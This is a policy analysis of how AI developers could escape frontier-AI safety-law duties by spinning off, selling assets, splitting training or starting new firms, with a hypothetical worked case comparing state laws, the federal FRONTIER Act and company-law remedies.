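# Preventing AI developers from escaping safety obligations by restructuring, spinning off or starting new companies

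## What AI safety laws require, and how a change of company could remove the duty

Frontier AI safety laws require companies that train the most powerful AI models to plan for catastrophic accidents and misuse, publish those plans, and report serious incidents to the government. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws since September 2025, and a federal bill is pending in Congress. All four texts place their duties on companies. Owners can divide, sell, merge or close a company, or start another, often within weeks and often for reasons unrelated to safety law. After such a change, the duty may stay with the old company, pass to a new one, or lapse because no company fits the statutory description any more. The outcome depends on the law's wording and on general company law.

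### Companies as legal persons

A legal person is anything that can own property, sign contracts, owe debts and appear in court in its own name. Human beings are legal persons, and so is a company once a state registers it. Registration takes a short filing, a modest fee and usually a few days at most. The company owns its computers and models, while the shareholders own only shares in the company. They also do not owe its debts. Under this rule, called limited liability, a shareholder who invested $100 can lose that $100 but normally nothing more. Anyone the company owes money to, including a state collecting a fine, can collect only from the company's own assets.

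A company can own shares in other companies, which is how corporate groups arise. A subsidiary is a company that another company controls, usually by holding more than half the votes, and the controlling company is its parent. A holding company is a parent that does little besides own shares in other companies. Each company in a group is a separate legal person with its own property and obligations, even if employees and customers see the group as one business.

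Suppose a parent company, P, owns all of a subsidiary, S, which trains a large AI model. A statute requires anyone who "has trained" such a model to publish a safety plan. S must publish one, but P has not trained a model, so it has no duty under the statute unless another provision covers it, even if P chose S's directors and paid for its computers. If S breaks the law, the state fines S, which may have little money. P can also quickly register a second subsidiary, T, which starts with no record of violations.

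Legislators know that a change of company could remove a safety duty, and they can add wording to address this. They commonly do so by counting a company together with its affiliates, meaning the companies that control it, that it controls, or that share a controller with it. In rare cases, courts also disregard the legal separation between companies.

The effect of a sale on these duties also depends on whether the buyer acquires the company or only its assets. If the buyer acquires all the shares, the company remains the same legal person and keeps every duty. But when a buyer takes only the model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), the code and the customer contracts, the seller's duties stay with the seller by default.

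### Who owes what

The three state laws and the federal bill share most of their terms. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a person that has trained, or begun training, such a model. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those above a size threshold. The state laws set the threshold at $500 million of revenue in the preceding calendar year, including affiliates' revenue, while the federal bill uses a mix of revenue and AI spending over 36 months.

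The first of these laws was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which legislators rewrote in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). As of December 2026, only the California law is in force. The table below combines a comparison of the state laws from *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, with the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as introduced.

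| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Federal FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | Not law |
| Safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
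| Incident report | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly, large developers | Yearly, large developers; continuing assessment for the very largest |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Yearly | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million per violation per day |

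The duties center on "catastrophic risk", which is roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do so in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

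The state laws require little of small frontier developers. When they release a new or substantially changed frontier model, they must publish a transparency report with the release date, languages, intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the developer. They must also report critical safety incidents, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state laws define incidents narrowly. Theft of model weights, for example, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The federal bill has no such condition, so a developer would have to report the theft even if no one was hurt.

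A large frontier developer also has to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework describes how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it guards unreleased weights, how it responds to incidents, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company sends the state a summary of those internal-use risks, by default every three months. None of the three states sets how safe a model has to be. In *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill sets no specific standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. The federal bill would have a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements. The state can still penalise a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, which means that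 many of the duties these laws enforce are ones the developer set for itself.

A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the change, with a justification, within 30 days. A new company has no earlier framework to change, so on the face of these provisions it could adopt weaker commitments than the business it grew out of without having to explain why.

Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit. California's legislators removed planned audits, due to start in 2030, from SB 53 before it passed. From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an auditor, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor checks each year whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and transparency rules, and the developer then publishes a redacted report. The federal bill would require a similar yearly audit. Developers in its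 top tier would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, which is harder than checking compliance. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Defying the order would carry penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

In the New York and Illinois legislation, the penalties for failing to file reports, making false statements or violating a framework apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents, but those clauses do not fine them for failing to do so. A company that drops out of the large tier therefore loses its heavier duties and also the main financial reason to perform the lighter ones. The federal bill would close that gap, since its penalties for breaking the transparency and incident rules apply to frontier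 developers of every size.

### The federal bill in December 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to two House committees. The original version would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the statutes this clause targets.

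Trahan has since changed course. On 19 November she released an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, but ten days later there was still no full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him, according to a Politico report cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a competing proposal that would let the Homeland Security Department order the most powerful systems to be slowed or shut down. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. On 2 December, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States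 Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. For now, the definitions in state law determine who has which duties, and the stricter state rules would remain in force if Trahan's outline became law.

### One company, five moves

Larkfield, a hypothetical company, has $2 billion in yearly revenue and has trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the statutory threshold. It offers the model to customers in California, New York and Illinois. It owes the heavier duties in California now and will owe them in the other two states when their laws take effect. Larkfield has also spent about $3 billion on AI development over the past three years, which would make it a large developer under the federal bill, but not a very large one.

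Larkfield would have little reason to reorganise just to escape a fine in New York, where a first violation costs at most $1 million, or 0.05% of a year's revenue. The federal bill would give it a stronger reason, since a single violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, about 18% of revenue. Even without large fines, some managers might want to avoid an outside auditor or a public promise that the state can enforce. A company can also escape a duty by accident, when it reorganises for tax or financing reasons without considering safety law.

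In Move A, Larkfield's head of research and a dozen senior colleagues resign, register a new firm and start building their own model. Larkfield's duties stay the same. The question is whether the new firm must have a framework and an audit, given that it had no revenue last year. It becomes a frontier developer only when it begins a training run of the required size. Researchers often leave to start rivals, and a small firm without a product is arguably the kind that legislators meant to exempt. Yet these founders know most of what Larkfield knows about building powerful models, and the situation also changes if Larkfield supplies the money or the computers and keeps a say in what they do.

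In move B, Larkfield puts its training unit into a new company and gives the shares in that company to its own shareholders, a transaction known as a spin-off. At first, the same people own both companies, and neither company owns the other. This move could remove the framework and audit duties, along with the duty to justify changes to the framework. Larkfield keeps the revenue and the history of having trained a frontier model. The new company has the researchers and the plans for the next model, but as a separate legal person it has not yet trained a model or earned any revenue. Whether Larkfield is still a frontier developer could depend on the tense of a verb. In California and New York, a frontier developer is someone who "has trained" a frontier model, whereas the engrossed text of the Illinois bill (the version with a chamber's amendments written in) uses "trains". Having given up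 training, Larkfield might still be a frontier developer in New York but arguably not in Illinois. Another question is whether having the same shareholders makes the two companies affiliates.

Move C is an asset sale in which Larkfield sells the model weights to a new company, which takes over offering the model to the public. This puts the transparency report and incident reporting in doubt, as well as the framework. New York, Illinois and the federal bill all make a large developer renew its registration when ownership of a frontier model passes to someone else. But the definitions depend on training, and the buyer has trained nothing. If it fine-tunes the model, its own computing might be a tiny fraction of 10^26, but the statutory count includes the original run as well as any fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A lawyer could use those words to argue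 either that the buyer has become a frontier developer or that it has not. Larkfield has to maintain a framework for "its" frontier models, but may no longer have any. If the model then causes a disaster, it is unclear which company has to tell the state within 72 hours.

In move D, companies divide the training itself. Larkfield and two other firms might build the next model together, each contributing exactly 10^26 operations. The threshold is *more than* 10^26, so no single contribution crosses it, but the finished model does because the definition of a frontier model counts all the computing that went into it. Every duty, down to the basic transparency report, therefore depends on who "trained" the model. New York and Illinois define a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which might make the three firms one developer. It would still be unclear which of them has to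 publish the framework, and how much cooperation amounts to acting in concert. In a second version, Larkfield trains the model alone but on a partner's computers. If the partner only rents out machines, most people would say that Larkfield trained the model. That becomes less clear when the partner also supplies engineers, helps decide what to train and keeps a copy of the weights.

In Move E, the owners either dissolve Larkfield or place it under a new holding company. If they dissolve it, the duties at stake are the continuing ones: preserving the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years (as Illinois requires), reporting incidents that involve copies still in use, and paying penalties for old violations. A company that has paid out its assets and closed would struggle to do any of this, although company statutes commonly let creditors pursue a dissolved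 company for a limited time. If the owners instead add a holding company, Larkfield remains the same legal person and keeps its duties, but the decision to release a model may shift to a parent board that has published no framework. The owners could later transfer the business to a sister company and leave Larkfield a shell.

The wording of the U.S. House of Representatives bill makes this last move harder to judge. An emergency order under the bill would bind the developer, its affiliates, and the "successors and assigns" of both. The provisions on the framework, the audit and the incident reports don't include that phrase. A court might decide that the omission was deliberate and that a successor starts without those duties, or it might conclude that the drafters expected general company law to transfer them.

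## The case for judging each new or independent firm on its own

The simplest answer to Larkfield's five moves is to judge each company only by what it has itself trained, earned and spent. A new firm would start with no duties, take on the light ones when it begins a frontier training run, and take on the heavy ones when it grows large. On this view, the founders in Move A have not escaped any duties, because legislators never meant the heavy ones to apply to a firm of that size. The state laws mostly work this way, though they also count affiliates' revenue.

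### Why lawmakers exempt newcomers

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose a framework, an audit and the related filings cost $10 million a year. Larkfield would pay 0.5% of its revenue, while a start-up whose only money is $100 million from investors would spend a tenth of it in a year. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, predict that such costs would leave a more concentrated market with fewer choices for consumers. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has a financial interest in the question because it invests in AI start-ups, but fixed costs do take a larger share of a small firm's money.

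They also argue that revenue is the right measure of size. Thresholds based on computing power go out of date as computers improve. Thresholds based on training cost are hard to apply when several firms contribute to one model. If one developer spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that another developer spent $40 million pre-training, it is unclear what the fine-tuned model cost. By their estimate, up to 90% of the true cost of a model comes before the final training run, so even a high cost threshold could catch small firms trying to keep up. A company with substantial revenue, by contrast, can afford lawyers and auditors.

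California's legislators accepted a version of this argument. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said SB 53 had two tiers in order to put the stricter duties on "better-resourced" developers while keeping a baseline for everyone else. Late amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, praised the exemptions in its letter supporting the bill, arguing that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models.

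Larkfield's duties belong to the company, and the researchers who resign in Move A may be leaving because they dislike how it handles safety. If the duties followed them, a dozen engineers with no computers would need an outside auditor, and employers would gain a new way to discourage staff from leaving. The auditor would also have nothing to examine, because a three-week-old firm has no models or weights. Once the firm starts a frontier training run, the lighter duties apply, and in California the law's whistleblower protections apply too.

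The strength of these arguments depends on how small a frontier developer can be. Most AI start-ups never come near 10^26 operations and have no obligations under any of these laws. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, then 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. Faster chips lower that cost. So the size exemption mainly protects firms that can spend roughly $100 million on a single training run but don't yet earn much. Some of these firms would find an audit a real burden, but a firm that has raised $3 billion probably would not.

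### When the heavier duties begin

Under SB 53, whether a firm is a large developer depends partly on its revenue in the preceding calendar year. A firm founded in 2027 had no revenue in 2026, so unless it has affiliates, it cannot be a large developer in 2027, whatever it trains. After that, its own revenue can move it into this more heavily regulated tier only on 1 January. New York adopted the same test in 2026, replacing a definition based on computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

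Call the founders' firm in Move A Marlow, and suppose it is fully independent of Larkfield and spends $60 million a month on AI development. Its first three years might go like this:

- **January 2027:** The founders register Marlow, which owes nothing.
- **September 2027:** Marlow starts training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It is now a frontier developer and must report incidents.
- **April 2028:** It releases the model with a short transparency report and begins earning $50 million a month.
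- **December 2028:** Nine months of sales come to $450 million, just under the line.
- **January 2029:** Marlow still counts as small, although it is now selling at a rate of $600 million a year.
- **January 2030:** Its 2029 revenue was $600 million, so the heavier duties begin.

That is 28 months after training began and 21 months after the release. If sales had been $60 million a month, 2028 revenue would have been $540 million and the heavier duties would have started a year earlier.

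Larkfield Labs, the company that Larkfield spins off in Move B, gets there sooner because it has customers waiting. Suppose the spin-off takes place on 1 July 2027, and that having the same shareholders does not make the two companies affiliates. Labs begins training in August and releases a model on 1 February 2028. Larkfield's customers switch to it and pay $150 million a month. Labs passes $500 million in May but still counts as small until 1 January 2029. For 18 months, researchers who used to work under a published framework have no legal duty to follow one, even as they train and release a new model. If Labs had waited until October 2028 to release it, sales for the year would have been only $450 million, and Labs would have stayed small throughout 2029 as well.

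Both firms count as newcomers under the revenue test. Legislators may have wanted the delay for Marlow, but it is much harder to defend for Labs, where the same people are doing the same work for the same shareholders.

### Revenue is a weak guide to risk

In *More on SB 53* (2025), written while the bill was still before the legislature, the technology policy analyst Neil Chilson made the basic objection to exempting developers with lower revenue. He argues that if legislators are worried about what powerful models can do, the developer's revenue is irrelevant, since a model of a given size "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". Chilson grants that the exemption may have a practical benefit, keeping the law from protecting incumbents, but he attributes it to coalition-building. He also thinks the risks are small and that the bill's costs outweigh its benefits for companies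 of every size. Because his objection is about consistency, a legislature could meet it either by extending the duties to exempt developers or by dropping them altogether.

Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, made a similar complaint in a letter that the committee reproduced. The last two represent large technology companies, which would gain if their smaller rivals had the same duties. But the groups also quoted a more neutral source, the expert working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill. The working group's final report, published in June 2025, cautioned against the usual measures of company size because small entities, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential and potentially risky models. LawAI, a legal research organisation, agreed in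 its comments on the draft that, for now, computing thresholds combined with other measures are better than thresholds based on the developer.

Company-wide revenue is a poor way to classify AI developers because it can include firms whose main business is something else and exclude specialists. Chilson cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, most of which have little to do with AI development. A supermarket chain of that size would count as a large developer from the first day of its first frontier training run, while a specialist laboratory with no product would not. Chilson also warns of "cliff effects", where firms hold back growth to stay below a threshold, and notes that large buyers can outsource regulated work to small, exempt firms.

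For example, under Move B, Larkfield Labs could license its model only to Larkfield for $400 million a year, while Larkfield sells access to the public for $2 billion. If the two companies are not affiliates, this arrangement would never make Labs large under the state test. Larkfield's owners lose nothing by setting the license price low, because they own both companies.

The gap is widest for a company with plenty of capital and no sales. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had this problem with the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (GAAIA), the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. They released it on 4 June 2026, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Under GAAIA, a company needed more than $50 million of revenue in the previous calendar year to count as a frontier developer, and more than $500 million to count as a large one.

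A blog post from that July, *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, pointed to Safe Superintelligence, a start-up led by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. With over $3 billion in funding and no revenue, the company could have trained a frontier model without having to tell anyone, though the post offers no evidence that it has done so. Its author later called this gap the "Ilya loophole". California's law has a milder form of the gap, since such a laboratory would still have the lighter duties but would never need a framework.

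### Counting what a firm spends

When Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks after releasing GAAIA, they had rewritten the thresholds. The U.S. House of Representatives bill has three tiers:

- **Frontier developer:** no minimum revenue or spending.
- **Large:** more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending.
- **Very large:** more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending.

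For the upper two tiers, the bill counts the combined figures of a company and its affiliates over the preceding 36 months, recalculated on the first day of every month. A company that becomes large would have 90 days to publish a framework, retain an auditor and register. No company would have to do any of this until a year after enactment.

The bill counts everything a firm spends on AI development, including failed runs and early research, so nobody has to work out what a particular model cost or divide that cost among its contributors. This answers the practical half of Appenzeller and Perault's case against cost thresholds. They could still object, correctly, that money already spent is not available for compliance, but a firm that has spent $1 billion in three years can probably afford an auditor.

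The monthly test also shortens the wait for a framework. Suppose Congress had enacted the bill by early 2027. By the end of May 2028, Marlow has spent $1.02 billion and earned $100 million, so it becomes large on 1 June and must have its framework by 30 August, 16 months earlier than under the state laws. If Larkfield Labs spends at Larkfield's old rate, about $83 million a month, it reaches $1 billion after a year. It becomes large on 1 July 2028 and must have a framework by 29 September, about three months earlier than under the state laws. Both deadlines still fall well after the firms release their first models.

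A longer look-back period only helps with companies that have past spending to count. The 36-month window would keep Larkfield in the large tier for about two years after it stopped spending on AI, as long as it still had revenue. But Labs's count would start at zero on the day of the spin-off. Computers that Larkfield gives Labs for free might not count either, because the bill measures amounts "paid or incurred" and Labs would have paid nothing for them.

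Accounting rules could add further delay, but the bill avoids this by counting spending whether a company treats it as an immediate expense or as a long-term asset. A firm that buys $1 billion of chips for training could therefore meet the spending test on the first day of the next month. A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball instead counts spending recognised under standard American accounting principles, which on one reading would spread the cost of the same chips over several years.

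Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, proposes a different combination. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research and development budget above $1 billion. An agency would review these criteria at least annually. The budget criterion closes the Ilya loophole, because it covers a laboratory without revenue if it spends enough. Counting only AI revenue also leaves out the supermarket chain, unless its own AI budget exceeds $1 billion a year. However, the framework has just one tier, so a firm below both financial thresholds would have no obligations under it, not even to report incidents. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says that Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill based on the framework with members of Congress.

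Proposals in Massachusetts have moved the same way. *Senate No. 2630* copied California's revenue test. A later House amendment, *Amendment #166 to H5562*, would classify a frontier developer as large if it had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the preceding calendar year.

The state Senate passed its own version of the wider economic development bill on 24 July, according to the Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation's *MTF Summary of the Senate Mass Wins Act* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that a conference committee was considering the legislation by early September, and that Anthropic supported its AI provisions while OpenAI and Google opposed them. In letters to legislators, OpenAI asked for yearly audits like those in Illinois instead of an outside evaluation every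 four months.

The table shows the date by which Marlow, Larkfield Labs and a third invented firm would each need a safety framework under each test or, for Massachusetts, the date on which each would become a large developer. The third firm starts in January 2027, spends $150 million a month on AI research and sells nothing. The comparison is based on every test being in force by early 2027.

| Test | Marlow (Move A) | Larkfield Labs (Move B) | Laboratory with no revenue |
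|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | 1 January 2030 | 1 January 2029 | Never |
| GAAIA draft | 1 January 2030 | 1 January 2029 | Never |
| FRONTIER Act | 30 August 2028 | 29 September 2028 | Never |
| Massachusetts amendment | 1 January 2030 | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2028 |

The Massachusetts test catches the third firm but doesn't cover the other two any sooner, because it keeps the calendar year. The FRONTIER Act covers those two sooner but misses the third. A legislature could combine the two approaches by testing every month and counting either revenue or spending. The laboratory with no revenue would then qualify as large on 1 August 2027, after seven months of spending, and would need a framework by 30 October. Some start-ups would face audits before they had sold anything, which Appenzeller and Perault want to prevent, but only those that had already spent $1 billion.

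### What a new firm can still avoid

As written, the FRONTIER Act only partly closes the Ilya loophole. It brings a laboratory without revenue into the lowest tier, but the large tier requires both revenue and spending, so the laboratory could spend $10 billion and never need a framework or an audit. It would have to produce a transparency report only when it deployed a model, which means making the model available to others for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A laboratory that used a frontier model only internally would have to report incidents but would have few other obligations, unless the government issued an emergency order. This gap matters because the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment, according to the committee analysis of SB 53.

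Even a firm that passed both thresholds in its first month would not become large until the first day of the next month. It would then have 90 days, which is long enough to finish a training run already under way.

The thresholds could also become easier to stay under. The bill would let a Commerce Department official raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a new firm build an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the firm would have no obligations under the bill until Congress lowered the computing threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

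Finally, a firm that sells mainly to one friendly customer can choose how much revenue it has. The federal threshold of $50 million over three years is much harder to stay under than California's $500 million in one year, but Larkfield Labs could do it by licensing its model to Larkfield for $16 million a year, or $48 million in total. Those fees would fall far short of its research costs. The shareholders would have to invest the rest, and the bill's revenue test would probably not count that investment.

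## The case for relying on general company law and liability

Legislatures could leave these gaps to the courts. Judges have dealt with sham companies for more than a century, and general company law already lets them hold a company's owner or the buyer of its assets liable, or recover property it has given away. On this view, AI statutes need no special rule about restructuring, and such a rule would burden ordinary deals. If any merger, refinancing or sale of a division might carry safety duties with it, buyers would spend more on lawyers and offer lower prices, even when nobody was trying to avoid those duties. The creditors of a failed developer could lose most, because its model weights might be the only asset it had left to sell.

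Whatever AI statutes require, tort law also lets people sue a developer for compensation if its carelessness injures them. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that American courts judge carelessness by what is reasonable, not only by what is customary. In 1932 a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for having no working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one. A developer too small to be required to have a safety framework could therefore still lose a lawsuit for skipping tests that published standards recommend.

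Delaware law requires company directors to monitor risks that are "mission-critical" to the business, and Gadinis (2026) argues that recent jury verdicts against technology companies bring consumer safety within that duty. This duty applies before any accident happens. But directors owe it to the company, so shareholders are usually the ones who sue, and they may welcome a restructuring that saves money.

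### When a parent answers for its subsidiary

Courts can make shareholders pay their company's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. The test varies by state. Claimants must generally show that the owners dominated the company, according to *Piercing The Corporate Veil* (Huelskamp, 2026). New York courts also require proof that the owners used their control to commit a "fraud or wrong". The law firm Skadden examines two recent decisions on this requirement.

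Nobody can predict the results of veil-piercing cases with much confidence. The legal scholar Stephen Bainbridge has called veil piercing "rare, unprincipled, and arbitrary", a description that Stoll Keenon Ogden's *Kentucky Court of Appeals Squarely Holds Veil Piercing is Applicable to LLCs* (2026) repeats. Douglas Barnard and Peter Oh found somewhat more order when they used machine-learning models to classify 16,202 court opinions. They explain in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Humans, Machines, and the Corporate Veil* that it matters whether the owners gave the company enough money and whether it observed formalities, such as keeping its own records. A well-advised parent company can easily meet both conditions.

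*United States v. Bestfoods*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1998, offers a second route. Under the federal Superfund law, the "owners or operators" of polluted sites must pay to clean them up. *U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript* (Cannon and Michaels, 2003) explains that the Court held a parent company could be liable either because a court pierced the corporate veil or because the parent had itself operated the polluting facility. A parent is an operator if it runs the plant, but not if it only carries out normal oversight, such as choosing the subsidiary's directors, approving its budget and setting its general policies. The parent's environmental affairs director had "played a conspicuous part in dealing with the toxic risks", according to the law firm Reed Smith (1998), so the Court told the trial court to look again at what the parent's staff had done.

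Direct liability fits the AI statutes better than veil piercing does. "Trained" describes something a company did, much as "operated" does. If a parent's engineers run the training job on a subsidiary's computers, a court could find that the parent trained the model and is a frontier developer in its own right. No one would have to prove fraud, and the duty would apply from the start of the run. But a parent that only picks the directors and pays for the computers would probably escape direct liability, because that kind of control is ordinary under *Bestfoods*.

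### Following the assets

Courts make four exceptions to the default rule that liabilities stay with the seller when a company sells its assets:

- **Assumption:** the buyer agreed to take on the liabilities, expressly or by implication.
- **De facto merger:** the deal was a merger in all but name, typically because the seller's shareholders received shares in the buyer and the seller then closed.
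- **Mere continuation:** the buyer is the same business with the same owners under a new name.
- **Fraud:** the parties made the deal in order to escape the liabilities.

Fraudulent transfer law covers gifts and underpriced sales as well as purchases. A court can undo a transfer, or make the recipient pay its value, if a company made it intending to hinder, delay or defraud creditors. A creditor is anyone with a right to payment, even a disputed or uncertain one. Creditors can also win without proving intent if they show that the company received less than reasonably equivalent value and that it was insolvent or had too little capital left for its business. The time limit is commonly four years under state law and two under the federal Bankruptcy Code.

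A claim of this kind produced the largest environmental recovery in the Justice Department's history as of 2014. Kerr-McGee, an American energy and chemicals company, owed large sums for contaminated sites nationwide. It moved its valuable oil and gas assets into a new company, also called Kerr-McGee, and renamed what remained Tronox, according to *Oil & Gas Journal*'s *Anadarko settles legacy claims against Kerr-McGee for $5.15 billion*. Tronox kept the chemical business and the cleanup liabilities. Kerr-McGee spun off Tronox in 2006, and the oil company Anadarko bought the new Kerr-McGee later that year. Tronox went bankrupt in 2009.

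In December 2013 a bankruptcy judge ruled that the reorganisation was fraudulent, which exposed Anadarko to as much as $14.1 billion in damages, according to Law360 (2014). Anadarko settled the following April for $5.15 billion, of which about $4.4 billion was for environmental cleanup and claims. The case is good evidence that courts can impose liability despite a spin-off, even after another company has bought the part that kept the valuable assets. But the settlement did not take effect until January 2015, as the EPA records, about nine years after the spin-off, and the creditors got a little over a third of the maximum damages.

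Johnson & Johnson tried a different method with the lawsuits claiming that its talc products, including baby powder, caused cancer. Texas law lets a company divide in two and choose which assets and liabilities each part gets. In 2021 the group used this law to put its talc liabilities in a new company, LTL Management, while another company kept the consumer business. LTL then filed for bankruptcy, which would have let J&J settle the claims in a single proceeding without going bankrupt itself. Lawyers call this manoeuvre the Texas two-step.

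Courts have rejected all three of J&J's attempts to resolve its talc claims through a subsidiary's bankruptcy. They dismissed LTL's first bankruptcy in 2023 because the company was not in financial distress, since J&J had promised to fund it. LTL immediately filed again, and a judge dismissed that case on the same grounds, according to Verus' *J&J's Third Bankruptcy Filing for Talc Claims*. In 2024 J&J moved the liabilities into another subsidiary, Red River Talc, which filed in Texas and offered about $9 billion to settle around 90,000 claims.

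Judge Christopher Lopez dismissed that case too, on 31 March 2025. Cadwalader's *Johnson & Johnson's "Red River" Bankruptcy Strategy Sinks on Third-Party Release Issues* (2025) describes problems with the vote and the plan's terms. The plan needed the support of 75% of the affected creditors and initially had 70%, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. It would also have released J&J and hundreds of related entities from liability without the consent of every claimant. The Supreme Court had restricted such releases the year before. Bloomberg Law's *Future Claims Rep for J&J Loses Bid to Revive Bankruptcy Plan* (2025) reports that Lopez refused to reconsider in April.

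J&J's failures are weaker support for relying on the courts than they seem. None of the three rulings undid the division of the company. The first two depended on how much money was available to LTL, so a subsidiary with a poorer parent might have passed the same test. According to The Texas Lawbook, Lopez considered it legitimate to resolve mass claims through bankruptcy and so rejected the plaintiffs' argument that J&J had acted in bad faith.

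### The five moves in court

None of these tools affects Move A, because Larkfield does not own Marlow, the firm its former researchers founded, and has transferred nothing to it. Supporters of general company law would call this the right result, since they want to protect ordinary departures. If Larkfield's engineers ran Marlow's training, Larkfield might count as a developer of the new model under the reasoning in *Bestfoods*, but it probably would not if it provided only money and advice.

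Move B resembles Tronox, except that Larkfield can still pay its debts. Larkfield gives its training unit to Larkfield Labs and gets nothing in return, because the shares in Labs go to Larkfield's shareholders. That would be a fraudulent transfer if it left Larkfield unable to pay its debts, but Larkfield has $2 billion in yearly revenue, and the duty to publish a framework is not a debt. Veil piercing doesn't help much either. It normally makes owners liable for their company's obligations, but Labs and Larkfield are sister companies, so neither owns the other. Some states let courts treat sister companies as a single business, and others don't.

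In Move C, the result depends on who buys the weights. An unrelated buyer that pays a fair price in cash fits none of the four exceptions. If Larkfield's own shareholders set up the buyer and Larkfield then closes, the buyer might fit two or three. Even then, the only obligations it clearly inherits are those Larkfield already owed, such as a fine or damages for an earlier accident. The general exceptions don't settle whether the buyer must also maintain a framework and report new incidents. That depends on the AI statute, and this gap is one reason statutory successor rules exist.

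Partnership law could help with Move D. In most states, companies that carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership whether or not they meant to, and each partner is liable for the partnership's debts. If Larkfield and its two collaborators own the new model together and share the profits, a court could treat the partnership as the single developer that trained it. They can avoid this by each taking a copy of the weights and selling access separately. When Larkfield trains on a partner's computers, a court would again have to decide who ran the training.

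General company law is strongest against Move E. If Larkfield's owners pay themselves its assets and leave a fine or a damages award unpaid, its creditors can often recover the money. If the owners move the business to a sister company and leave Larkfield a shell, creditors can argue that the sister company is a mere continuation of Larkfield, as well as claim fraudulent transfer. But there may be little to recover, since a state fine of $1 million would hardly justify a lawsuit as large as Tronox.

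### Duties that are not debts

Most of the tools above were designed to help creditors recover money, and they work less well for a government that needs documents from a company. A safety framework is useful only if it exists before the dangerous training run, and an incident report is useful only if it arrives while officials can still respond, so money paid nine years later can't replace either.

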